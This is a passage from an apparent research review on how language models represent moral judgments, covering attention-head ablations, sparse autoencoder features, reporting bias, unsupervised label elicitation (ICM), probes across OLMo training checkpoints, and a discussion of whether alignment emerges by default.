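The ten heads contributed about equally to moral judgments and to judgments by other norms. Liga and colleagues divided the heads' share on moral pairs by their share on pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares were equal. Across the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals lie within 0.8 to 1.25, the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful difference. The ratio varied more among individual models, from 0.70 to 1.22, but no model had a much larger share on moral pairs.

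Without the cue word "morally", the heads still had four to five times the share of ten heads chosen at random, so they were not just responding to that word either.

The original search might have missed heads that are specific to morality, so the researchers chose ten heads using a random half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. This gave a ratio of 1.04 with the cue. Heads chosen in the same way for other norms gave a ratio of 1.01 in favour of pairs about those norms. Even the new search therefore found almost no specialisation.

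Removing the original ten heads reduced the gap by a median of 23% on moral pairs with the cue and 28% on pairs about other norms, while removing random sets of heads reduced it by about 1% on average. The researchers also tested the heads on text they had not written, using 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. Half described something acceptable, such as training an enormous dog to shake hands. Removing the heads reduced the average score difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads.

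That is a large loss, but it mostly weakens the verdicts without reversing them. In one of the three prompts, an acceptable scenario outscored an unacceptable one about 90% of the time before the removal and 86% of the time afterwards. Other parts of the model can evidently still distinguish most of the scenarios. Every ETHICS scenario is moral, so this test shows that the heads matter for moral judgment but not whether they are specific to it.

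The heads also contribute when no one's conduct is at issue. They accounted for about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about norms than on pairs about things, such as good and bad harvests. To find out why, the researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the cue, the heads' share of the effect was the same on these pairs as on the pairs about norms, but with the cue it was about halfway between their shares for norms and things. This result is a little less secure because language models, not people, checked the labels of the added pairs. Still, it suggests that the heads handle good and bad in general and matter somewhat more when a person is involved.

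In a further experiment, the researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states for the better and worse versions of the pairs, and used the resulting direction to steer the models on other phrases. In all 14 models, this made the evaluation more positive for moral pairs, for pairs about other norms and for harvests. Directions computed from moral pairs alone and from pairs about other norms alone had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94. Pairs that involve no conduct gave a similar direction, with similarities of 0.62 to 0.88. Contrasting good things with bad ones, without any moral examples, would therefore recover most of these models' "moral direction".

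### Features that respond to the word "morally"

Attention heads are hard to interpret one by one, so many researchers look for "moral" features with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Each vector is a feature, and researchers usually label it by the text that activates it. Liga and colleagues used 14 of these autoencoders and found 37 to 222 features in each that distinguished the original moral prompts from neutral ones.

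Most of these features turned out to detect the cue word. Descriptive phrases, such as the one about a good harvest, make little sense when followed by "is morally", but they activated the features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Dropping "morally" from the moral prompts cut the activation to between 1 and 33% of its former level. Ending the prompt with "ethically" kept it at about four fifths in most of the autoencoders, and "socially" at about half. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" had hardly more effect than giving no cue at all, so the activation depends on the word at the position where it is measured.

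In an ordinary study these features would have been mistaken for moral ones, because the moral prompts ended in "is morally" and most of the neutral ones in "is typically". The researchers also chose smaller sets of features by comparing moral prompts with prompts about other norms, and these did mostly favour moral content. The autoencoders reproduced very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they may have missed moral features in the models. The results for the heads are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the autoencoders.

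### Information that is specific to morality

The models can still often distinguish matters of morality from matters of manners or other standards. Liga and colleagues gave the models each phrase followed by "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words such as "morality", "safety", "manners", "beauty" and "evidence". After five example sentences, the most probable standard matched the annotators' choice for 81 to 92% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the examples, the figure was 54 to 76%.

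Topic could explain part of this success, so the researchers wrote "twins", each made of two pairs that share the same situation and edit and differ only in who bears the consequence. In one pair, someone drives off without fastening a child's seatbelt, and in the other, without fastening their own. In 84% of twins, the models gave moral words more probability for the version that endangers someone else. The models have evidently learned something close to the distinction between wrong and imprudent acts, at least in cases like these.

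This information affects the verdict only slightly. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers found the direction in the hidden state that makes moral words more likely, then removed it or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11%, and affected other pairs less or not at all. In four Llama models, removing a few hundred neurons that respond differently to moral pairs had a similar effect (5 to 9%). But in the twin test those neurons mattered almost equally for both versions, so they seem to respond more to the kind of situation than to whether it is a moral matter.

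Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used a different method and found a component shared among moral concepts in base models. Linear probes for six moral foundations produced directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The probes distinguished morally charged sentences from neutral ones, regardless of whether the conduct was good or bad. They are therefore closer to a test of whether a model detects moral content than of how it reaches a verdict, and the result is compatible with a shared mechanism for verdicts. Reblitz-Richardson also notes that emotional salience, which the study did not control for, could explain the shared component.

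### Telling moral value from pleasantness

If a model's sense of moral value overlaps with its sense of other kinds of good, morality may influence judgments where it isn't relevant. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this with 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication. They described each action in sentences with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, then asked people and models to rate the sentences separately for morality and grammar. People's two sets of ratings were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, while Qwen2.5 7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, that model rated the grammar of two well-formed sentences at −3.77 for one about abandoning one's children and 9.29 for one about paying for clean water.

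The influence ran mostly from morality to grammar. Qwen's moral ratings followed human moral ratings almost perfectly and barely changed with grammar. When the researchers flipped the moral direction inside the model, its grammar ratings came closer to the human ones, so the moral signal had been interfering. The hidden states of base models showed the same overlap between morality and grammar, so post-training cannot be the only cause. The overlap need not affect a model's answers, though. Large closed models showed no such effect on grammar ratings, and in the open models it largely disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

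Cho and colleagues also ran a control that the BERT work lacked, using scenarios with no moral content that were either pleasant, such as the first warm day after a long winter, or unpleasant, such as finding a rotting rat behind a cupboard. In the 11 models whose moral and grammar ratings had been mixed up, the grammar ratings had an average correlation of 0.18 with pleasantness, compared with 0.37 with morality. Pleasantness explained more of the ratings of an object's price, correlating significantly with them in 8 of 19 models.

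This is decent but not conclusive evidence that the models' moral scale is more than a pleasantness scale. The effect could be stronger because counterfeit cancer medication is a more extreme case than a dead rat. Pleasantness and morality are also hard to separate. An AI model's ratings of the two were perfectly correlated in the original sentences, and pairing wrongs with pleasant details in the grammar set only lowered the correlation to 0.57.

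### What becomes of the moral direction

BERT's direction matches human answers, but the word "moral" now looks too narrow for it. The direction came from verbs that contrast good acts with bad ones, and in all 14 newer models such a contrast mainly yields a direction for good versus bad in general. Nobody in these studies tested BERT, which differs from the newer models in architecture and training. A simple way to check whether its direction also separates good from bad outside morality would be to score good and bad harvests, or won and lost raffles, along it.

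Base models separate approved acts from condemned ones, but the evidence undermines the claim that they do so with parts reserved for morality. Psychologists disagree about the same question in people. Elliot Turiel treated morality as a domain distinct from convention, while others see moral judgment as one use of a general capacity to evaluate conduct. Liga and colleagues take no side on human minds, and a finding about attention heads gives little reason to take one.

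Their study covers short English phrases and models of at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, which might have developed more specialised parts. It also measures verdicts mainly through words such as "good" and "wrong". When the researchers instead asked the models to choose between two options labelled A and B, removing the ten heads still reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, against 5% for random heads. But removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing each of the random sets did in only 6 of the 14 models. So it is unsettled even for these small models whether the parts that produce a verdict also guide a choice, and nobody has yet worked out what the heads compute.

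## Everyday norms that text rarely states

Base models learn about right and wrong from text, which is a poor record of ordinary conduct. Hardly anyone writes that a guest shouldn't go through the host's drawers, or reports that a guest didn't. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this tendency to report the unusual and leave out the obvious. It makes base models' success at learning everyday norms puzzling, since people have the least reason to state the norms they share most widely.

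### Word counts that misstate the world

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) argues that the things text mentions often are not necessarily common in the world. In Google's counts of words and phrases from about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. A program that took these counts literally would conclude that people murder almost four times as often as they breathe. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" raises the count for breathing to only 1.9 million. "Was late" occurred fifteen times as often as "was on time". In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile as planes did, but the web text contained more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes as of motorcycle crashes.

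Gordon and Van Durme gave two explanations for why text leaves things out. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Listeners already know that people have two legs, so a speaker mentions legs only when describing "a man with one leg". The second is that people write more about what they care about, so reports of a forest fire give the number of houses lost but rarely the number of chipmunks. Gordon and Van Durme's word counts are examples and don't establish how widespread the distortion is.

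### Whether larger models correct for it

A language model could do better than a simple count because it combines evidence from many contexts, but the first results were discouraging. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used published statistics to estimate how often people perform various actions in a lifetime. They compared these estimates with the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave the same actions in sentences such as "The person is …". The mismatch, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 2.94 for word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2. The models were more accurate than the counts for some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, but they overestimated rare events such as dying even more than the counts did. In one template, BERT's most likely verb after "The person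 is" was "killed".

Colour offers a simpler test. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers about the colours of 521 common objects. For the 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, picking the colour that most often precedes the noun in books was right 43.9% of the time. RoBERTa (42.9%) and GPT-2 (40.4%) did no better.

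Much larger models did. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested GPT-3 and PaLM on the same objects, with five worked examples in the prompt. The smallest GPT-3 named the typical colour of 19.7% of the single-colour objects and the largest 82.3%, while the largest PaLM reached 80.8%. Across all the objects, as PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, its correlation with human judgments rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and its correlation with word counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. The larger models were evidently doing more than memorising which colour words appear next to which nouns. They might still have memorised longer passages that mention an object's usual colour, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

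Colour may be an easy case. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five models on 1,215 pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave a higher probability to a teacher buying a laptop than to a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent in rating a nanny tutoring a boy as more likely than a boy tutoring a nanny. Norms concern acts that are possible, so learning them may be more like the second task. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) traces lasting weaknesses in models trained on captioned images to reporting bias. It argues from scaling trends that more data and bigger models alone won't remove these weaknesses, though those trends may not hold at much larger scales.

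### How text could teach an unstated norm

These studies measured knowledge of actions, objects and events. Extending their findings to morality takes several further steps, most of which are argument.

The first step is that people write about violations of norms more than compliance. The counts for murder and lateness support this directly, but they cover only two norms. For other norms, the claim follows from Grice's principle. People expect one another to keep promises and pay for their shopping, so saying that someone did so is usually uninformative. The same reasoning suggests that the most obvious norms go unsaid. If someone announced that you shouldn't push strangers off railway platforms, they would seem to be joking or to have a recent incident in mind.

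Frequent reports of murder need not teach a model that murder is routine or acceptable, because the model also learns to predict the words around the act. Reports of theft, for example, come with arrests, apologies and angry replies. Reporting bias may therefore do less harm to moral knowledge than to knowledge of colours. It could even help, since each report of a theft is an occasion for somebody to condemn it, while each mention of a green banana makes the usual colour harder to learn. This is also an argument rather than a finding, because none of the studies above compared the two cases.

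Gordon and Van Durme suggested looking for unstated facts in sentences that take them for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. The table uses invented sentences to apply their idea to norms and to show other ways a writer can reveal a norm without stating it.

| How the writer reveals the norm | Invented example | What a reader can infer |
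|---|---|---|
| Blame | "What kind of person reads someone else's letters?" | Letters are private |
| A narrated consequence | "She took money from the till and lost her job." | Employees must not take the takings |
| A presupposition | "I forgot to thank my hosts." | Guests owe their hosts thanks |
| A disappointed expectation | "He found my wallet but didn't hand it in." | Finders should return lost property |
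| An excuse | "I only lied to spare her feelings." | Lying needs a justification |

Knowing these norms would help a model predict such sentences, so the mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The best support is the position of "nurse" in Bolukbasi and colleagues' word vectors, where indirect evidence from many contexts outweighed a misleading count.

A test of disappointed expectations went less well. Shwartz and Choi asked models to choose the more likely outcome of an event, and added statements such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite" to the ones the models scored. This lowered accuracy for four of the five models, partly because they were insensitive to "not". But the experiment tested whether models could use such sentences when answering, not what they had learned from reading them, and the models were tiny by current standards.

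If this mechanism is right, models should also make characteristic mistakes. People break some norms so rarely that there is little blame to learn from, and a model would have to infer these norms from related ones. A model could also rate harmless activities as worse than they are if people mostly write about them when something goes wrong. This might explain why BERT picked "dangerous" as the most likely description of helping old people, though there are other possible explanations.

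### Paying people to write the norms down

Several research groups have tried to fill the gap by asking people to write down norms that usually go unsaid. For Social Chemistry 101 (Forbes et al., 2020), crowd workers read descriptions of about 104,000 everyday situations and wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb", such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Moral Stories (Emelin et al., 2021) contains 12,000 short narratives. Each gives a norm, a situation and a person's goal, followed by one action that respects the norm and one that breaks it, with a consequence for each. Unlike ordinary text, the dataset therefore has as many examples of compliance as of violation.

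Jiang and colleagues combined these two collections with others, including part of ETHICS, into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds about 1.7 million judgments. They rewrote the material as questions and answers, generated opposed pairs of statements, and presented the result as a description of what the participants thought, without claiming that the participants were right. They then trained a language model called Delphi on it. In the first version of their paper, in 2021, human evaluators rated 92.1% of Delphi's judgments as accurate, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a base model that was given no examples. They concluded that scale alone does not give a model human values.

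The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Delphi had learned from a huge number of judgments like the ones in the test, which also taught it what form an answer should take. GPT-3 had to work out what the evaluators wanted from the question alone. A base model can fail at that and still represent the norm, as Hu and Levy's work on prompting suggests. The 2021 result does show that asking a base model directly, without examples, elicited very little. A better test would give the model some idea of the task without telling it any of the answers.

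### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method that does roughly this. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) takes a set of claims without labels and searches for the set of "true" and "false" labels that makes most sense to a base model as a whole. The score for a labelled set *D* is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

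P(D) is mutual predictability. The program hides each label in turn, shows the model the claim along with all the other labelled claims, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. I(D) measures how many labels contradict each other, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so the search proceeds in small steps:

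1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, show the model the claims labelled so far, and assign the label that it finds more probable.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with a certain probability, which is smaller for larger losses and falls as the search goes on.
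5. Repeat, sometimes returning to claims that already have labels, so that early mistakes can be corrected.

Suppose there are four claims: (1) it's rude to quit a job without notice, (2) it's polite to quit a job without notice, (3) it's kind to visit a sick friend, and (4) it's unkind to visit a sick friend. Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. The table shows the scores of four labellings with α set to 1, counting each contradictory pair once. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity, all four labels within each row have the same probability.

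| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The labelling that matches ordinary morality scores highest. The third row scores badly because no simple rule connects its labels, which makes each one hard to predict from the others. The labels in the last row are the easiest to predict, but they contradict each other. The second row reverses ordinary morality and is still consistent. It scores lower only because the model gives "true" a lower probability as a label for claims that contradict ordinary morality. That difference in probability comes from pretraining and could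 not come from logic alone.

Wen and colleagues applied ICM to tasks such as spotting common misconceptions, where a base model fine-tuned on its own ICM labels reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for one fine-tuned on the correct labels.

### Moral benchmarks without human labels

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral judgments. They used four base models: Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. They compared ICM with asking the base models directly, asking the chat versions with and without many labelled examples, and fine-tuning chat versions on human labels.

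On 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, the smaller Llama base model did barely better than chance when asked directly, and the larger one reached about 75% accuracy. The Llama chat versions scored about 8 percentage points higher than their base versions. With ICM, all four base models reached at least 81%, higher than the chat versions even when those had labelled examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on ICM labels raised accuracy a little more, and for three of the four models it slightly outperformed fine-tuning on human labels.

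ETHICS divides moral questions by ethical tradition. Alizadeh and colleagues used 1,024 items from each of four parts. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Part of ETHICS | Model | Base model asked directly | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58% | 80% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-70B | under 80% | 94% |
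| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |

These results are strong for models that received no moral labels at this stage, and they cover more kinds of judgment than the paired ETHICS statements on which BERT's moral direction scored 84%. They also affect how to interpret the GPT-3 figure, since a base model can score close to chance when asked directly and still contain enough information to match people's judgments most of the time.

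The third benchmark combines 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 claims such as "women have the right to equal pay". Alizadeh and colleagues counted an error whenever a model failed to affirm a right. The error rate was 12.0% for base models asked directly, 9.9% for chat models and 4.1% with ICM. Many of the claims are about how the world is, so a model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country may be describing the country correctly. Alizadeh and colleagues instead interpret the errors as social bias. Error rates fell sharply when the claims said that people "should have" a right, which fits both explanations. ICM also rewards predictable labels, and the expected answer to each statement is the same for all 213 groups, so it will tend to find that answer for reasons that have little to do with fairness.

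### How much of the gain comes from ICM

Part of the improvement may come from showing the model what the task looks like. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put examples with random labels in the prompt for the original non-moral tasks (*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*). This alone closed 53 to 93% of the gap between asking directly and giving many correctly labelled examples. Feeding the model's own answers back as examples, while enforcing consistency, closed 83 to 100%. Alizadeh and colleagues did not include a random-label baseline, so their results can't separate the effect of coherence from the effect of seeing a few questions in the right format.

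Shrivastava and colleagues also found a stray space at the end of the original prompts, which led base models to predict a number where the answer should be and probably lowered their direct scores. On the misconceptions task, the consistency rule relied on the correct labels, since it required answers with the same correct label to receive the same label. When they reran ICM on a set of helpfulness judgments, accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. The moral results may still be right, but they need replication, preferably with the simpler methods run alongside.

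These checks matter more for explaining why ICM works better than direct questions than for determining whether base models contain the norms. If random labels are enough to draw out a correct moral judgment, the model must already have contained the information, because random labels carry none.

### Moral knowledge or a salient pattern

ICM rewards coherent labels, but many patterns can make labels coherent. Labels based on the length of each claim, for example, would predict one another very well. They would score close to 50% on a moral benchmark unless length happened to correlate with wrongness. Accuracies above 80% therefore show that the labels follow something closely related to people's moral judgments, though it is less clear what.

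Wen and colleagues showed that ICM finds only what is already prominent in the model. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and used ICM to pick the better poem in each pair. It did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. ICM's success on the Norm Bank therefore means that something like everyday approval is prominent in base models.

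The difficulty comes when the data contains two prominent patterns. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a base model political statements that could be sorted by factual accuracy or political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The team used a method related to ICM that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. ICM itself might behave differently, but nothing in its score would prevent the same mistake. In moral data, the obvious competing patterns are again pleasantness and goodness in general, and a model could label most of the Norm Bank correctly using either.

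One result counts somewhat against pleasantness. ICM did worst on the utilitarian part of ETHICS, which asks which of two experiences is more pleasant. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences across people, but their own example doesn't require any such weighing. It compares two accounts of playing hide and seek with a younger brother, who giggles in one and wears himself out enough to nap in the other. Both are pleasant, and they differ only slightly. The evidence is weak because a method that detects only a coarse contrast between pleasant and unpleasant would also struggle with such pairs. Claims for which the two patterns give different answers, such as an enjoyable betrayal or a tedious duty, would be a much better test.

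The models' training data may also have included the benchmarks. ETHICS and the datasets used to build the Norm Bank had been public for years when developers trained these four models, and a pretraining corpus could easily contain copies of them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this concern for their own tasks. If it applies here, some of the "unsupervised" labels originally came from paid annotators.

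These benchmarks also provide little evidence about the norms that text mentions least. ETHICS excludes scenarios on which annotators disagreed, which leaves widely shared norms, but the annotators still wrote about whatever came to mind. People online often discuss quitting a job without notice but rarely mention that guests shouldn't look through a host's drawers, and the second norm may be just as rare in scenarios written on request. A test of unstated norms would need to select them by how rarely people mention them, then check whether accuracy falls.

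## How moral distinctions form during training and with model size

Tests on a model's checkpoints, unlike tests on the finished model, can show when it learned to separate approved acts from condemned ones. Reblitz-Richardson probed 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a base model with about 1.5 billion parameters from Ai2, which also made Olmo 3. The checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, from step 0, when the parameters were random, to step 36,000. By then the model had been trained on about 76 billion tokens, less than 4% of the finished model's total.

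### Loaded words first, whole sentences later

At every checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on each of the model's 16 layers, using four sets of sentence pairs. Two sets are moral. One has 240 pairs that differ in a single loaded word, such as "betrayed" or "greeted". The other has 200 "compositional" pairs, built on four constructions, in which milder words determine whether the same act is right or wrong. The remaining two sets are for comparison. One swaps a positive adjective for a negative one ("excellent food", "terrible food"), and the other contrasts correct sentences with ungrammatical ones.

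| What differs | Example | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Inviting a new colleague to lunch to make her feel welcome, or unwelcome | 0.64 |
| Target | Giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger, or to a wealthy one | 0.59 |
| Consequence | Holding on to savings to provide for the children's education, or to deprive them of it | 0.61 |
| Role | A judge accepting a gift to free an innocent prisoner, or a guilty one | 0.57 |

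Reblitz-Richardson defines the onset of a distinction as the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy, averaged over all layers, reaches 0.70.

| Pairs | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, one loaded word | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Moral, compositional | about 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

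Loaded moral words were easy to separate after only about 2 billion tokens. The first two distinctions appeared within a single interval between checkpoints, while the other two developed over several thousand steps. The exact order is less certain. For the compositional pairs, the onset ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 depending on how Reblitz-Richardson divided the pairs into training and test sets. Each of the other three onsets was measured with only one division, so the gap between moral words and sentiment could be due to chance.

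### Vocabulary or moral judgment

The order of onset exactly matches the last column of the table. A word-count classifier, which ignores word order, gets 86% of the loaded-word sentences right. Words like "betrayed" appear alongside different words than "greeted" does, and a network can pick up this difference long before it can interpret a sentence. The onset at step 1,000 may therefore only show that moral vocabulary is easy to separate from neutral vocabulary. The probes average the hidden states across the sentence, which loses much of the information about word order, so the late onset for syntax does not show that the model learns morality before grammar.

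To test whether a probe picks up more than vocabulary, Reblitz-Richardson trained one on three of the compositional constructions and tested it on the fourth, which has almost none of the same contrasting words. Word counts help little here, because learning that "protect" marks the acceptable version doesn't help with "hungry" and "wealthy". On the finished model, the word-count classifier scored 0.598 and the probe 0.848, nearly as high as a probe trained on pairs of every kind (0.858). On the role pairs, where word counts help least, the probe still scored 0.81.

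On the same test, accuracy at the early checkpoints rose from 0.55 at step 0 to 0.67 at step 2,000, 0.78 at step 5,000 and about 0.82 at step 9,000, then barely changed. The model was evidently combining words to some extent before the official onset at step 5,000, which is based on an average that includes weak layers. The distinction was clearest in the middle layers, 8 to 10. Averaging over layers may also partly explain the low plateau of 0.77.

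This is good evidence that the model learns more than a list of bad words within its first 20 billion tokens. It is less clear what the probe responds to, because word counts are a weak baseline. A word-count classifier treats "safe" and "welcome" as unrelated, but even simple word vectors reflect that both are pleasant, so a probe could transfer by tracking pleasantness. The target pairs are evidence against this explanation, since "hungry" is less pleasant than "wealthy" but appears in the description of the better act, and the probe scored at least 0.80 on every construction.

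It is harder to rule out that the models are responding to how surprising a sentence is. In most of the examples that Reblitz-Richardson prints, the immoral version is also the odder one, such as inviting a colleague to lunch to make her feel unwelcome, or giving one's last loaf to the rich. The automatic checks on the pairs covered length, overlap, duplicates and strongly loaded words, but not how probable each sentence was, and a model trained to predict text is bound to be sensitive to probability. Adding pairs in which the odd version is harmless would show how much of the result depends on surprise.

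### Fragility and the problem of scale

Probe accuracy on the loaded-word pairs reached about 0.94 by step 4,000 and then levelled off, so it gives almost no information about the next 32,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson therefore proposed a second measure, fragility, which is based on how much random noise a trained probe can tolerate. The critical noise for layer ℓ is

σ*(ℓ) = min { σ ∈ S : A(f_ℓ, h_ℓ + ε) < 0.6 }, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

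Here h_ℓ is the hidden states of the test sentences at that layer, f_ℓ is the probe and A is its accuracy. The noise ε is a random amount added to each number in a hidden state, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. S is a fixed list of noise levels, which runs from 0.1 to 10 in the basic version and up to 100 in an extended one. A probe that scores 0.95, 0.93, 0.80 and 0.57 at noise levels of 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 has a critical noise of 3, the first level at which its accuracy falls below 0.6. If accuracy never falls below 0.6, the critical noise is set to the highest level in S. A low critical noise means that the distinction is fragile, for example because the two groups of sentences lie close together.

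Measured by critical noise, the moral distinction seemed to keep changing long after accuracy had levelled off. The average fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, and by then the late layers withstood about seven times as much noise as the early ones.

Both patterns were mostly artefacts of the scale of the hidden states. In OLMo-2 1B, the numbers in these states grow from a typical size of 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise of 0.3 is more than twice the typical size in an early layer but less than a third of it in a late layer, so early layers would look more fragile even if they represented the distinction equally well.

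Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this by rescaling each layer at each checkpoint to the same typical size, retraining the probes and adding the noise again. The late layers then tolerated only about twice as much noise as the early ones, and even this difference may not be real. The average critical noise hardly changed after accuracy levelled off, from 13.8 to 15.0. Similarly, the compositional pairs showed a clear decline in the raw values but none after rescaling.

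The corrected measure therefore gives much the same result as accuracy: the distinction forms in the first few thousand steps and changes little over the rest of the period. This weakens the paper's main claim, that fragility reveals development that accuracy misses. Reblitz-Richardson still considers raw values safe for comparing the same layer at different checkpoints, but this is hard to reconcile with the finding that rescaling removes the decline over training. Raw values are more defensible for comparing copies of one checkpoint, such as those Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned on stories or on moral statements, though even there scale accounted for much of the difference.

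### Larger models and an earlier study

Reblitz-Richardson also measured the critical noise of OLMo-3 7B at five checkpoints over a much longer stretch of training. It rose from 2.9 at step 0 to 5.3 at step 353,000 and 6.2 at about step 1.4 million. These are raw values, so growth in the size of the hidden states could explain the increase. Nobody has yet tested the compositional pairs on this model. Doing so would help show whether the plateau of 0.77 is due to the smaller model or the probes.

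In a further experiment on OLMo-3 7B, moral information was easiest to read in the middle layers during and after training, but interventions had the largest effect in layers 0 to 5. Reblitz-Richardson describes this experiment as exploratory and uncontrolled. Still, it suggests that we shouldn't assume the layer with the best probe is the one that most affects the output.

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, for five properties, including truthfulness, toxicity and stereotyping. These properties overlap with morality but are not the same thing. Probe accuracy rose early and then fluctuated for the rest of training, and it was highest in the middle layers. Reblitz-Richardson later found the same early plateau for moral words.

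Qian and colleagues also tested whether a distinction from pretraining was still usable after post-training. They computed a steering direction for truthfulness from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the hidden states of Amber's chat version. A combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 0.37 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 with a direction from the chat model itself. The halfway checkpoint evidently already had a truthfulness direction that the chat model could use.

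### The case for alignment by default

Probes are a poor way to study the effect of model size, because even small models score close to the maximum. Reblitz-Richardson later compared OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The angles between directions for different moral foundations were similar in the two models, and in the smaller one they settled early in training. The average critical noise, a measure of how robust the representations are, was 5.0 in the smaller model and 10.6 in the larger one, which Reblitz-Richardson calls "a clean scale effect". But these are raw values, and the noise levels went up to only 10 for the smaller model, compared with 100 for the larger one, so the smaller model's average could not have exceeded 10 however robust its representations were.

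Harry Law's essay for the Cosmos Institute, *Alignment By Default?* (2026), gives a theoretical reason to expect model size to have an effect. It responds to the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Law accepts that such combinations are possible but considers the thesis misleading about systems trained on human text.

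Law argues that meaning depends on use, so a model can't learn to predict language such as promises and excuses without also learning the norms that govern it. Someone who makes a promise takes on an obligation, and someone who offers an excuse admits that some standard applied. The model therefore acquires a "normative prior", a tendency to produce text that fits human norms unless something steers it elsewhere. On this view, post-training selects from tendencies that pretraining has already created, and alignment should deepen with scale because larger models learn richer representations of human norms.

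The weakest step in the argument is from representing norms to following them. Law raises this objection too, comparing a base model to an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well. Law replies that a model trained on the full range of human life has absorbed the structure that makes post-training work. That may be true, but it mainly bears on how easily developers can align a model, and gives much less reason to think that the model follows norms before they align it.

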